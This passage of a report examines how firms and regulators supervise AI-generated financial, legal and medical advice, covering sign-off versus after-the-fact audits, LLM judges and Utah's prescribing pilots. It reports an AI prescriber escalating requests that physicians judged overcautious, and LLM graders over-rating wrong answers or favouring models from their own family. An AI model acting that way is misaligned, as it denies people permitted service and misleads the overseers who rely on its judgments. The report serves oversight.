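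In *Jaime Arroyave Comment Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave, who ran compliance technology at a broker-dealer for several years, raised the same problem about the phrase "reasonably designed". It doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable, and firms acting in good faith may learn FINRA's interpretation only in an enforcement case. Arroyave also considers capturing the messages a bigger cost and risk than reviewing them. Firms depend on outside vendors to archive each new platform, and if a vendor's tool fails, the firm pays the fine and has nothing to review.

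Arroyave thinks AI reviewers need supervision too, and that a firm should be able to show which version of a model judged which message and how often it misses faults or raises false alarms. In the letter, Arroyave also asks that ambiguous or slangy language, such as "we killed that trade", go to a person by default. This request is weaker, because current models probably understand that phrase as well as most supervisors do. FINRA could ask for the reviewing software's error rates whatever it decides about approval.

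Investors' representatives and state officials are more worried about misleading communications reaching customers. Corso (2026) reported in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI and social media more closely, just as FINRA was considering giving them more leeway. PIABA, a group that represents investors in disputes with brokers, had fought the amendment that the SEC approved in October, which allows firms to show customers projected returns under certain conditions. PIABA argued that such projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

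Each change makes the other riskier. A principal ought to question projected returns, but under the July proposal a firm could decide that some messages containing them need no prior approval. The firm would have to justify that decision, because FINRA lists performance data as a factor.

FINRA does not expect any material loss of investor protection. But it has not measured how many faults principals catch before use, so it cannot estimate how many more would reach investors without their review. Under the test Ben Green proposes for government algorithms, an agency needs evidence for a form of oversight before adopting it. By that test, FINRA would have to make this measurement first. FINRA did ask commenters to support their views with data.

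### How advice about money goes wrong

A message can be fair and balanced and still be wrong for the person who receives it. Rule 2210 deals with the message. A separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, and requires the broker to act in that customer's best interest. The two safeguards differ a good deal in which failures they can detect:

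| Failure | Sign-off before release | After-the-fact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable recommendation that reads well | Only if the reviewer has the client's file | Only if the auditor has it; returns can mislead |
| Fact the client never mentioned | Only by asking the client | Seldom, unless the client complains |
| Stale tax rule | If someone looks up the current figure | Yes, by searching the logs |
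| Missing disclosure of a conflict | Yes | Yes, but after the client has read it |
| Bias towards the firm's own products | Rarely | Yes, across many answers |
| One flaw repeated to thousands | If the reviewer recognises it | Yes, and the logs show who received it |

Suppose a customer asks a brokerage's chatbot whether to move $40,000 of savings into shares. She owes $15,000 on credit cards at 22% interest and needs the other $25,000 for a house in the spring. The chatbot's draft recommends a low-fee index fund, explains that prices can fall and contains no false statement. A principal who sees only the draft would have no reason to reject it. A principal who also reads her file can stop the advice if the debt is recorded there, but otherwise somebody has to ask her about it.

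Evaluating the advice later may not reveal the mistake either. If the market rises 15% by spring, she will be delighted, and an auditor who looks at her returns will count the recommendation as a success. Unsuitable advice can look good for years and then fail for many clients in the same month.

AI assistants have also accepted false facts from users. The consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and other everyday matters to six AI tools and published the results in November 2025. The tools' overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. In one question, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free British accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to exceed the limit.

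Results on tax arithmetic were even worse. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models everything they needed to complete 51 simplified American tax returns, and even the best model got fewer than a third right. Today's models are much better at calculation, so a firm should not rely on that number. The ISA mistake may last longer, because a model can calculate perfectly and still start from the customer's error. Given Ahuja's results on company filings, a firm also cannot count on a tool's stated confidence to expose such mistakes.

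Tax rules go out of date on a known day. For savers under 50, the limit on contributions to an American individual retirement account rose from $7,000 in 2025 to $7,500 in 2026. If a model still gives the old figure, a saver who follows it will miss out on $500 of her allowance. She is unlikely to complain, because nothing visibly goes wrong, and a principal who remembers last year's figure will approve the answer. Software that compares each amount with a table of current limits would catch the error before release for almost nothing. A firm can also correct the error after the advice has gone out, because savers have until the following April to make the contribution.

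A conflict of interest can be invisible in any one answer. A firm's chatbot may favour the firm's own funds, perhaps because its source documents include the firm's marketing material, and each recommendation may still be defensible. Suppose the firm's funds are a fifth of the suitable choices but appear in 600 of 1,000 recommendations. Someone who reads all 1,000 together can see the bias, but a principal who approves them one at a time, between other tasks, probably won't.

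A missing disclosure is easier to catch, provided the reviewer knows what the message should disclose. Rule 2210 now lists what retail communications that recommend securities must disclose, such as whether the person who prepared the message has a financial interest in the security. FINRA's July proposal would delete the list and rely on the general duty to be fair and balanced. That may suit lawyers who want brokers and investment advisers under similar standards, but it would leave reviewers, human or automatic, with a vaguer requirement to check.

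The main difference between a chatbot and a bad adviser is that the adviser misleads only her own clients, while the chatbot can repeat an error to all of a firm's customers. If 60 customers ask a chatbot about a fund's exit fee every working day, and the firm takes five weeks to discover an error in the answer, as FINRA does for an advertisement, 1,500 people will have received the wrong answer. Prior approval would have prevented this only if the principal reviewing the answer knew the right fee.

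### Britain's emphasis on outcomes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, puts more weight on customer outcomes. An authorised firm must still issue or approve a financial promotion before the public sees it. But under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must also deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether customers get them and whether some groups do worse than others. The board must review the results at least once a year. Even a firm that approves every message must therefore evaluate outcomes afterwards. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

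Since April 2026 British firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", a ready-made suggestion for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as savers drawing down their pensions too fast. The firm defines the group and the suggestion in advance and does not have to assess each person's finances in full. Its staff can therefore approve the suggestion once, and the firm can then monitor the results.

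A chatbot that could only choose among such suggestions would be much easier to supervise than one that composed its own advice, because a specialist can properly examine 50 suggestions but not 50,000 conversations. The chatbot could still put a customer in the wrong group, for instance if she hadn't mentioned her credit cards, so the firm would have to test how accurately the chatbot sorts customers.

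Britain still requires an individual check on advice about giving up a guaranteed pension, a decision customers can rarely undo. A qualified pension transfer specialist must give the advice or check it. Anyone whose guaranteed pension is worth more than £30,000 must take such advice before transferring it.

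## How to evaluate answers after release

British law requires an individual check of advice on giving up a guaranteed pension. Few chatbot answers get such a check, so an organisation that releases answers unread needs a routine for finding the faulty ones. It has to log every exchange, choose which to read, grade the answers, find out what happened to the clients and act on the results.

### What to log

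The log should contain the full conversation, the model's instructions, any records the software retrieved, the final answer, the time and the exact model version, so that an auditor can reconstruct the whole exchange. In the urgent-care study of AMIE, the system became slow after 50 conversations, so Brodeur and colleagues switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but an auditor could check that only by knowing which model was used for each conversation.

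The log also has to make it possible to contact the client. A clinic can store names in a separate file and link them to conversations by a code, so that graders don't see them but a pharmacist can still phone the patient. To compare groups of patients, the clinic also has to record details such as age and language.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, kept a log like this for AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that managers could see the input, the warning and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. For about half of the clinicians, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging its warnings without showing them, so Penda could compare visits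 with and without its help. AI Consult advises clinicians, not patients, so there is no answer to sign off, but the same methods work for a chatbot that writes to patients.

### How many answers to read

Suppose that a share *p* of answers contain a serious error. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is approximately:

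**upper bound = 3 ÷ n**

A clinic that sends 1,000 answers a month and audits 10% of them reads 100. If it finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 3%, which allows for up to 30 such errors a month. Finding one serious error raises that upper limit to about 4.7%, and finding two raises it to about 6.2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the clinic would have to audit about 3,000 answers, which would take 30 months at 100 a month.

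How much an audit reveals depends far more on the number of answers audited than on the percentage. A service that sends 100,000 answers a month could read 3,000 in its first month by auditing 3%. A fixed audit share, like those in Utah's prescribing pilots, therefore reveals much less about a small service than about a large one.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every serious error. If the auditor catches only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*s·n*). If that fraction is 40%, a clean audit of 100 answers shows only that the error rate is below 7.5%, and finding the one-in-1,000 fault would take more than six years.

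### Reading risky answers more often

The clinic can learn more from the same 100 readings by concentrating on dangerous questions. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 monthly answers are about drug doses or interactions, and that five of these contain serious errors, as does one of the other 900. Auditing 100 answers at random would catch 0.6 of these errors on average. Auditing 70 drug answers and 30 others would catch about 3.5.

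This also makes rare faults quicker to find. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, but only in answers about drugs, affects 1% of the drug answers. The clinic needs to read about 300 drug answers to find it, which takes a little over four months at 70 a month.

The clinic can't simply report the share of audited answers that were faulty, because it chose the worst ones on purpose. It has to count each audited answer as many times as the number of answers it represents:

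| Type of answer | Sent | Audited | Errors found | Answers each audited one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses and interactions | 100 | 70 | 4 | 1.43 | 5.7 |
| Everything else | 900 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | | 5.7 |

The estimated error rate is 0.57%, although 4% of the audited answers were faulty. However, a single error among the 30 ordinary answers would add 30 errors to the estimated total and raise the rate to about 3.6%. The clinic should therefore combine several months of results before drawing conclusions about the ordinary answers.

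AI companies have the same problem with tests they build from difficult cases. OpenAI made some of its tests from conversations in which its models were not yet giving ideal responses, and its *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use.

Complaints, repeated questions and automatic warnings can also show which answers are risky. At Penda, independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Red visits were worth reading first, but an auditor who skipped the green ones would have missed many errors. The signals about which tests to order were no use for this, with error rates of 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

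### Grading by experts

Penda's study shows how much work good grading takes. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The graders did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult, or even that the study was about AI. They received training by video call, examples of each score and regular chances to ask questions.

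They still disagreed often. Two physicians graded each of 1,387 visits, and their scores were within a point of each other in only 66% to 78% of cases, depending on what they were grading. On whether the visit contained an error at all, their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Noisy grades like these can still show that one large group of answers is better than another, because the same noise affects both groups. They are much weaker evidence about a single answer, so a second expert should grade any answer that might lead the organisation to change or suspend the model. But a clinic shouldn't wait for the second grade before phoning a patient who may be in danger.

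Graders who read only the log also can't tell what the client left out. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stronger method at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which had AI help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Other physicians graded some of the notes afterwards, as in an ordinary audit. An organisation that can't do this for every case could do it for a few dozen, or phone some of the audited clients and ask about facts missing from the conversation.

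### Using a model as the grader

An LLM judge can cheaply read all 1,000 answers a month. Its instructions normally include a list of criteria, and sometimes examples of good and bad answers or a reference such as a drug guide. Two 2026 reviews examine how well this works in medicine.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Across the 13 studies in its comparison of agreement rates, LLM judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Median kappa was 0.78 across ten studies, and the median correlation between judges' and experts' scores was 0.69 across 13. Judges did better on narrow tasks, such as checking statements in a hospital summary against the record (89% agreement), than on grading mental-health counselling (73%). In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts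 only 51% of the time. The review also found that judges sometimes reward fluent or confident writing despite factual errors.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, are more critical. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the rest was three. Only 13 tested the judge for bias, and none tested whether its scores stayed stable over time. In 27 studies, every judge was a GPT model. The reviewers warn that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may have the same gaps in knowledge, so the two can agree on a wrong answer.

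In Penda's study, two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also graded the visits. Their grades matched the physicians' grades about as closely as the physicians' grades matched each other. But by the models' grades, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' grades. The models may have graded notes more favourably for following AI Consult's advice because it came from another OpenAI model, although the study does not establish this.

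An LLM judge did far worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). Three models took the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a ruling. The official examiners graded the rulings, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

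| Ruling written by | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Examiners' marks for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the judge would have passed three rulings that the examiners failed. It also barely distinguished the best from the worst. The judge and the examiners gave similar marks for the language of the two better rulings, which is consistent with the judge recognising legal style but not legal error. The examiners had also found the drafts convincing at first. Three rulings marked by one older model are too little evidence to dismiss current models as graders of legal work, but they do show that a law firm needs to test its judge on legal substance, which good marks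 for presentation don't measure.

### Calibrating the judge and correcting its count

To calibrate a judge, experts first grade a set of real answers without seeing its verdicts. The set must include enough faulty answers to measure how often the judge catches them. The organisation then compares the two sets of grades for each type of error, since a judge may catch wrong doses but miss omissions.

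Suppose that the judge flags 6% of all answers, catches 90% of faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The correction formula from the start of this report gives:

true error rate = (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2%

The judge flags 60 of every 1,000 answers, but only about 11 of those are faulty. A clinic that reported the uncorrected 6% as its error rate would overstate the true rate fivefold.

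Here too, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected error rate. If the clinic measured the false-alarm rate on 500 sound answers, the true value could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and the corrected error rate could be anything from zero to more than 3%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 sound answers.

It is usually better for experts to read the 60 flagged answers. If they confirm 11 faults, the clinic can divide 11 by the catch rate of 90% and estimate that about 12 of the 1,000 answers were faulty. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, and the clinic also learns which patients to call. Experts should still read a random sample of the unflagged answers in case the judge's catch rate is lower than the clinic thinks.

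### Finding out what happened to the client

For medical advice, the patient's chart may show whether the model was right. In the AMIE study, 100 patients chatted with the AI up to five days before an urgent-care appointment while a physician supervised. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but three times they clarified or corrected something, once because AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come. By the 3/*n* rule, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, since the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints.

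Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the chart, including later test results and specialists' notes. The diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments (90%). It was among the first three for 75% and first for 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with those of the patients' own clinicians without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally safe and appropriate, but the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

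The chart was not a fully independent check on AMIE, because the clinicians had received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment and no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. If AMIE influenced a clinician's diagnosis, the chart would agree with AMIE whether or not the diagnosis was right. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for those 52 patients, although it was still high for the other 46. An auditor should therefore report the test-confirmed cases separately. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, also point out that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better with AMIE than without it.

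Penda used comparison groups. In the first study, which covered 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to the physicians who graded the notes. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

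Later in 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial designed around patients' outcomes, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts read 2,000 of the clinical notes and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

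AI Consult improved the notes in both studies, but neither showed that it improved patients' health. Treatment failures are rare in primary care, and Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, estimates in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A clinic that advises 1,000 patients a month would take more than 11 years to reach that number. Such a clinic should use expert grades to track the quality of its answers and investigate each bad outcome.

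### What AI companies learn from their users

AI companies hold the largest logs. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

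OpenAI used this work to change the model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that answers falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. The company measured this in real traffic, automatic tests and tests graded by mental-health clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that met the standards rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

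Users in crisis are so rare that small errors can distort estimates of how many there are. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the users who were not in crisis, false alarms would outnumber real cases by more than six to one. OpenAI also set the standards and measured compliance with them, and evaluators can seldom tell from a chat log whether the user later came to harm.

Independent work on health advice is less encouraging. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from users in four countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. Roughly one in five health conversations was rated high-risk, and safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. These results are compatible with OpenAI's figures, because most health questions don't involve a mental-health crisis, and a company can fix the problem it is measuring while others persist. According to the study,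 earlier analyses of millions of conversations, such as one of Microsoft's Copilot, described what people asked about and left the safety of the answers to future work.

### Faults that appear only across many answers

Some faults are invisible to a professional who approves one draft at a time. For example, a supplier's update might raise the error rate from 1% to 2%, and a reviewer would hardly notice one more bad draft in every hundred. Auditors would have to grade about 2,300 answers from before the update and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

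A clinic that audits 100 answers a month can't wait that long. It should keep a few hundred past questions with expert-approved answers, including every question the model once got wrong, and test each new version on them before patients use it. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the clinic should repeat the test every week. It also has to regrade an old batch of answers whenever the LLM judge changes, or it may mistake a stricter judge for a worse model.

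Quality can also differ between groups of clients. If a tenth of the patients write in Spanish, a random audit of 100 answers includes only about ten of theirs, and finding no errors in those ten is still compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among Spanish-speaking patients. The clinic therefore has to sample Spanish conversations more heavily, as it does risky ones. The AMIE study could not have detected such a problem, because it admitted only patients whose main language was English.

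The quality of advice can differ between groups of users even when the model treats everyone alike. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that 6% of women's health conversations in Brazil, 9% in Pakistan and 11% in Nigeria were about a dependant, compared with 1% to 4% of men's. A model that is worse at questions about children would therefore give women worse advice on average.

Other faults develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations, and to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. An auditor who reads isolated answers would miss such failures. Auditors should instead sample whole conversations and, for clients at risk, read all of their recent conversations together.

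Reviewing answers one at a time can miss harms that develop slowly. Suppose a model often tells people with back pain that they can keep taking ibuprofen, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. Each answer might look reasonable, but a clinic that linked its log of answers to blood tests could find that kidney function was declining faster in patients who had received this advice. The clinic would have to compare them with patients in similar health, because people in more pain may ask more questions and also have worse kidneys to begin with.

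### Missing outcomes and missing logs

Evaluation after release depends on records that may not exist. In Penda's first study, about 61% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. If those patients were twice as likely as the others to still feel ill, the true share of the AI group who still felt ill was about 6%, not 3.8%. The later trial lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700 patients, but it had research staff and had asked patients in advance to agree to follow-up. A law firm can sometimes check a court's docket to see whether a client missed a deadline, but it has no such record for a worker who never claimed her wages because the model told her she had no case.

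Privacy limits what auditors may see. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found health disclosures in about a fifth of them. Users had typed direct identifiers, such as medical record numbers, in 632 conversations. An organisation that lets auditors or an outside judge model read its logs therefore shares sensitive information, even if it has removed names from the account data.

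Microsoft's researchers took strict privacy precautions in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Copilot conversations. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. The researchers analysed only the scores and labels that software had assigned to the conversations, and published only totals that each covered more than 200 users. These measures suit research on general habits but not a safety audit, because nobody could warn a patient who had received dangerous advice, and a fault that affected 150 people with a rare disease would never appear in the results. A clinic needs a small team with permission to identify patients when an audit finds something serious.

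Deleting logs protects clients too, but it can destroy the evidence of an error before anyone looks for it. A mistake in advice about a will may surface thirty years later, after the firm has deleted its chat history. The firm should base its retention period on how long the harm can take to appear. If it can't justify keeping whole conversations, it can at least put a copy of the advice in the client's file with the date and model version.

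### Acting on a finding

When an auditor finds a dangerous answer, the first step is to contact the client. Someone should call the patient on verapamil, tell her the earlier advice was wrong, ask whether she has taken Paxlovid with it and explain what to do now, though the call may come too late. Next, someone should search the log for everyone who asked about Paxlovid while taking a drug that it affects, because the model has probably made the same mistake before.

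The clinic should then stop the model from answering that type of question until it has fixed the fault. It should decide in advance what triggers a suspension and who can order one. Under a reasonable rule, the clinic would suspend a topic the same day it confirms a single error that could kill someone, but would suspend it for minor errors only if they exceed a set rate. New York had no such rule for its MyCity chatbot.

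Depending on the cause of the fault, the clinic might correct an outdated document, add a drug-interaction database, rewrite the model's instructions or go back to an earlier version. It should then retest the model on the questions that exposed the fault, reworded so that it can't pass by repeating a stored answer, and audit new answers on the same topic. If the fault had affected 2% of answers about drugs, the clinic would need to check about 150 new answers and find no instance of it to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

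Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what the evaluation finds. In the first month of Penda's study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Managers noticed this in the logs, checked that the alerts were mostly sound, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. Even so, two patients died during the study, and Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that both deaths were potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts.

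The later trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged that 71.6% of these decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

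## Moving from sign-off to later review: the Utah prescribing pilots

An organisation can also start with sign-off and relax it as evidence about the model builds up. Utah is trying this with AI systems that renew prescriptions and, more recently, with one that writes new prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a particular state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency regulating the field also signs the agreement. In return, the company accepts limits on what its AI may do and reports to the state every month.

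Doctronic, a telehealth company, was the first to get such an agreement for prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). It lets Doctronic's AI issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions written by a licensed clinician. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose, and it may renew only about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances or injections.

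### Doctronic's three phases

A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of the old bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with her record in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, and recent illnesses or laboratory tests. It then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a physician.

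What happens to a recommended renewal depends on how far the pilot has got:

- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI sends the renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly one of the whole system.

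So phase one is sign-off, and the later phases are after-the-fact evaluation. Phase two is unusually thorough for after-the-fact evaluation because a physician reads everything, but its value depends on how soon errors are detected. The agreement sets no deadline for the physician's review. State officials have since said it must come "soon after" the prescription, which could mean an hour or a week.

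The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. It sets no required level for any of these measures. The company must also report any harm it learns of, but no benchmark measures harm.

Utah's Office of AI Policy has since changed the test for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, had already described the rule as 250 per class in January 2026, so officials may have intended this from the start. Under the old test, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs came to about 1.3 per drug, and the state could have ended sign-off for blood thinners after a handful of cases. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes.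 If the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the AI can send renewals in every group without a physician reading them first.

A rarely prescribed drug can still advance if common drugs in its group account for most of the prescriptions. The heart drugs on Doctronic's original list included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and widely used blood-pressure tablets such as lisinopril. That group could have reached 250 prescriptions with very few of them for flecainide. The state has removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

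### Four companies, four tests

Utah has since made agreements with other companies. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion Health's agreement as a narrower version of Doctronic's, limited to psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. Legion's AI must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. August AI also renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and writing the first prescription, with prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

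| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Renew drugs on its approved list | Diagnose low-risk acne and prescribe drugs for the skin |
| Sign-off at first | One physician; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | One physician; 250 requests | One physician; every refill in phase one | Two physicians; every prescription in stage one |
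| Test for leaving sign-off | Benchmarks without numbers, and state approval | Over 98% agreement | Benchmarks in its agreement; no figure in the state's FAQ | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops in "hundreds of cases" |
| Next stage | Physicians review everything after issue, for 1,000 patients | The same for 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | AI may send refills directly to the pharmacist | Weekly review after issue |
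| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | No figure in the state's FAQ | At least 10% a month, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

A hard stop is a condition that requires the AI to block the request or pass it to a physician. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18.

Nolla has the lowest agreement threshold despite having the riskier task, possibly because a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no question, while two good doctors can choose different creams for the same patient. Nolla also has to satisfy two physicians, and it can prescribe only creams and gels, which excludes the most dangerous acne drugs, such as isotretinoin.

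### The first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

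| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

In about 65 of every 1,000 requests (6.5%), the physician held back a renewal that the AI would have sent. In phase two, the AI would send it, and the patient might have her tablets before the physician opened the case. If the missing item was a blood test, the physician would have to phone her and ask her to have one while she was taking the drug. Often that would be soon enough, because she had already been taking it for months. In phase three, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals, so they would see about three to seven of those 65 cases. Nobody would look at the rest unless the patient or pharmacist raised a concern.

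Many of these cases may have been harmless. A second physician reviewed those in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought it unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If that figure covers the renewals the AI recommended, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician found appropriate in only about 2% of all requests.

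But the second review could only improve the AI's score. The second physician reviewed renewals that the first had questioned, but apparently not those the first had approved, where the second might have found errors. A fair check would send the second physician a random sample of both.

The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. It is 97% if either physician's approval is enough and 91% if only the first physician's view counts. It falls to about 85% if overcautious escalations also count as disagreements. Legion would fail its first test at any of these rates. Utah needs to define agreement the same way for every company before a threshold is meaningful, and to publish the number of cases behind each rate. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives that number, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

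All three figures are also lower than the 99.2% Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. That figure came from a study, by its own founders and others, of how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 500 urgent-care consultations. These were not prescription renewals, so the study provided little evidence of how well the AI would handle renewals.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after seeing the overcautious decisions. That would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 who saw a physician unnecessarily. The tuned system would probably also approve some renewals that the AI now rightly escalates. The agreement rates measured before any such change would no longer apply to the system in use, so the count of 250 ought to start again.

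### What 250 cases can show

Legion's threshold of over 98% allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. This is a reasonable test of how often physicians and the AI disagree. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% about 89%.

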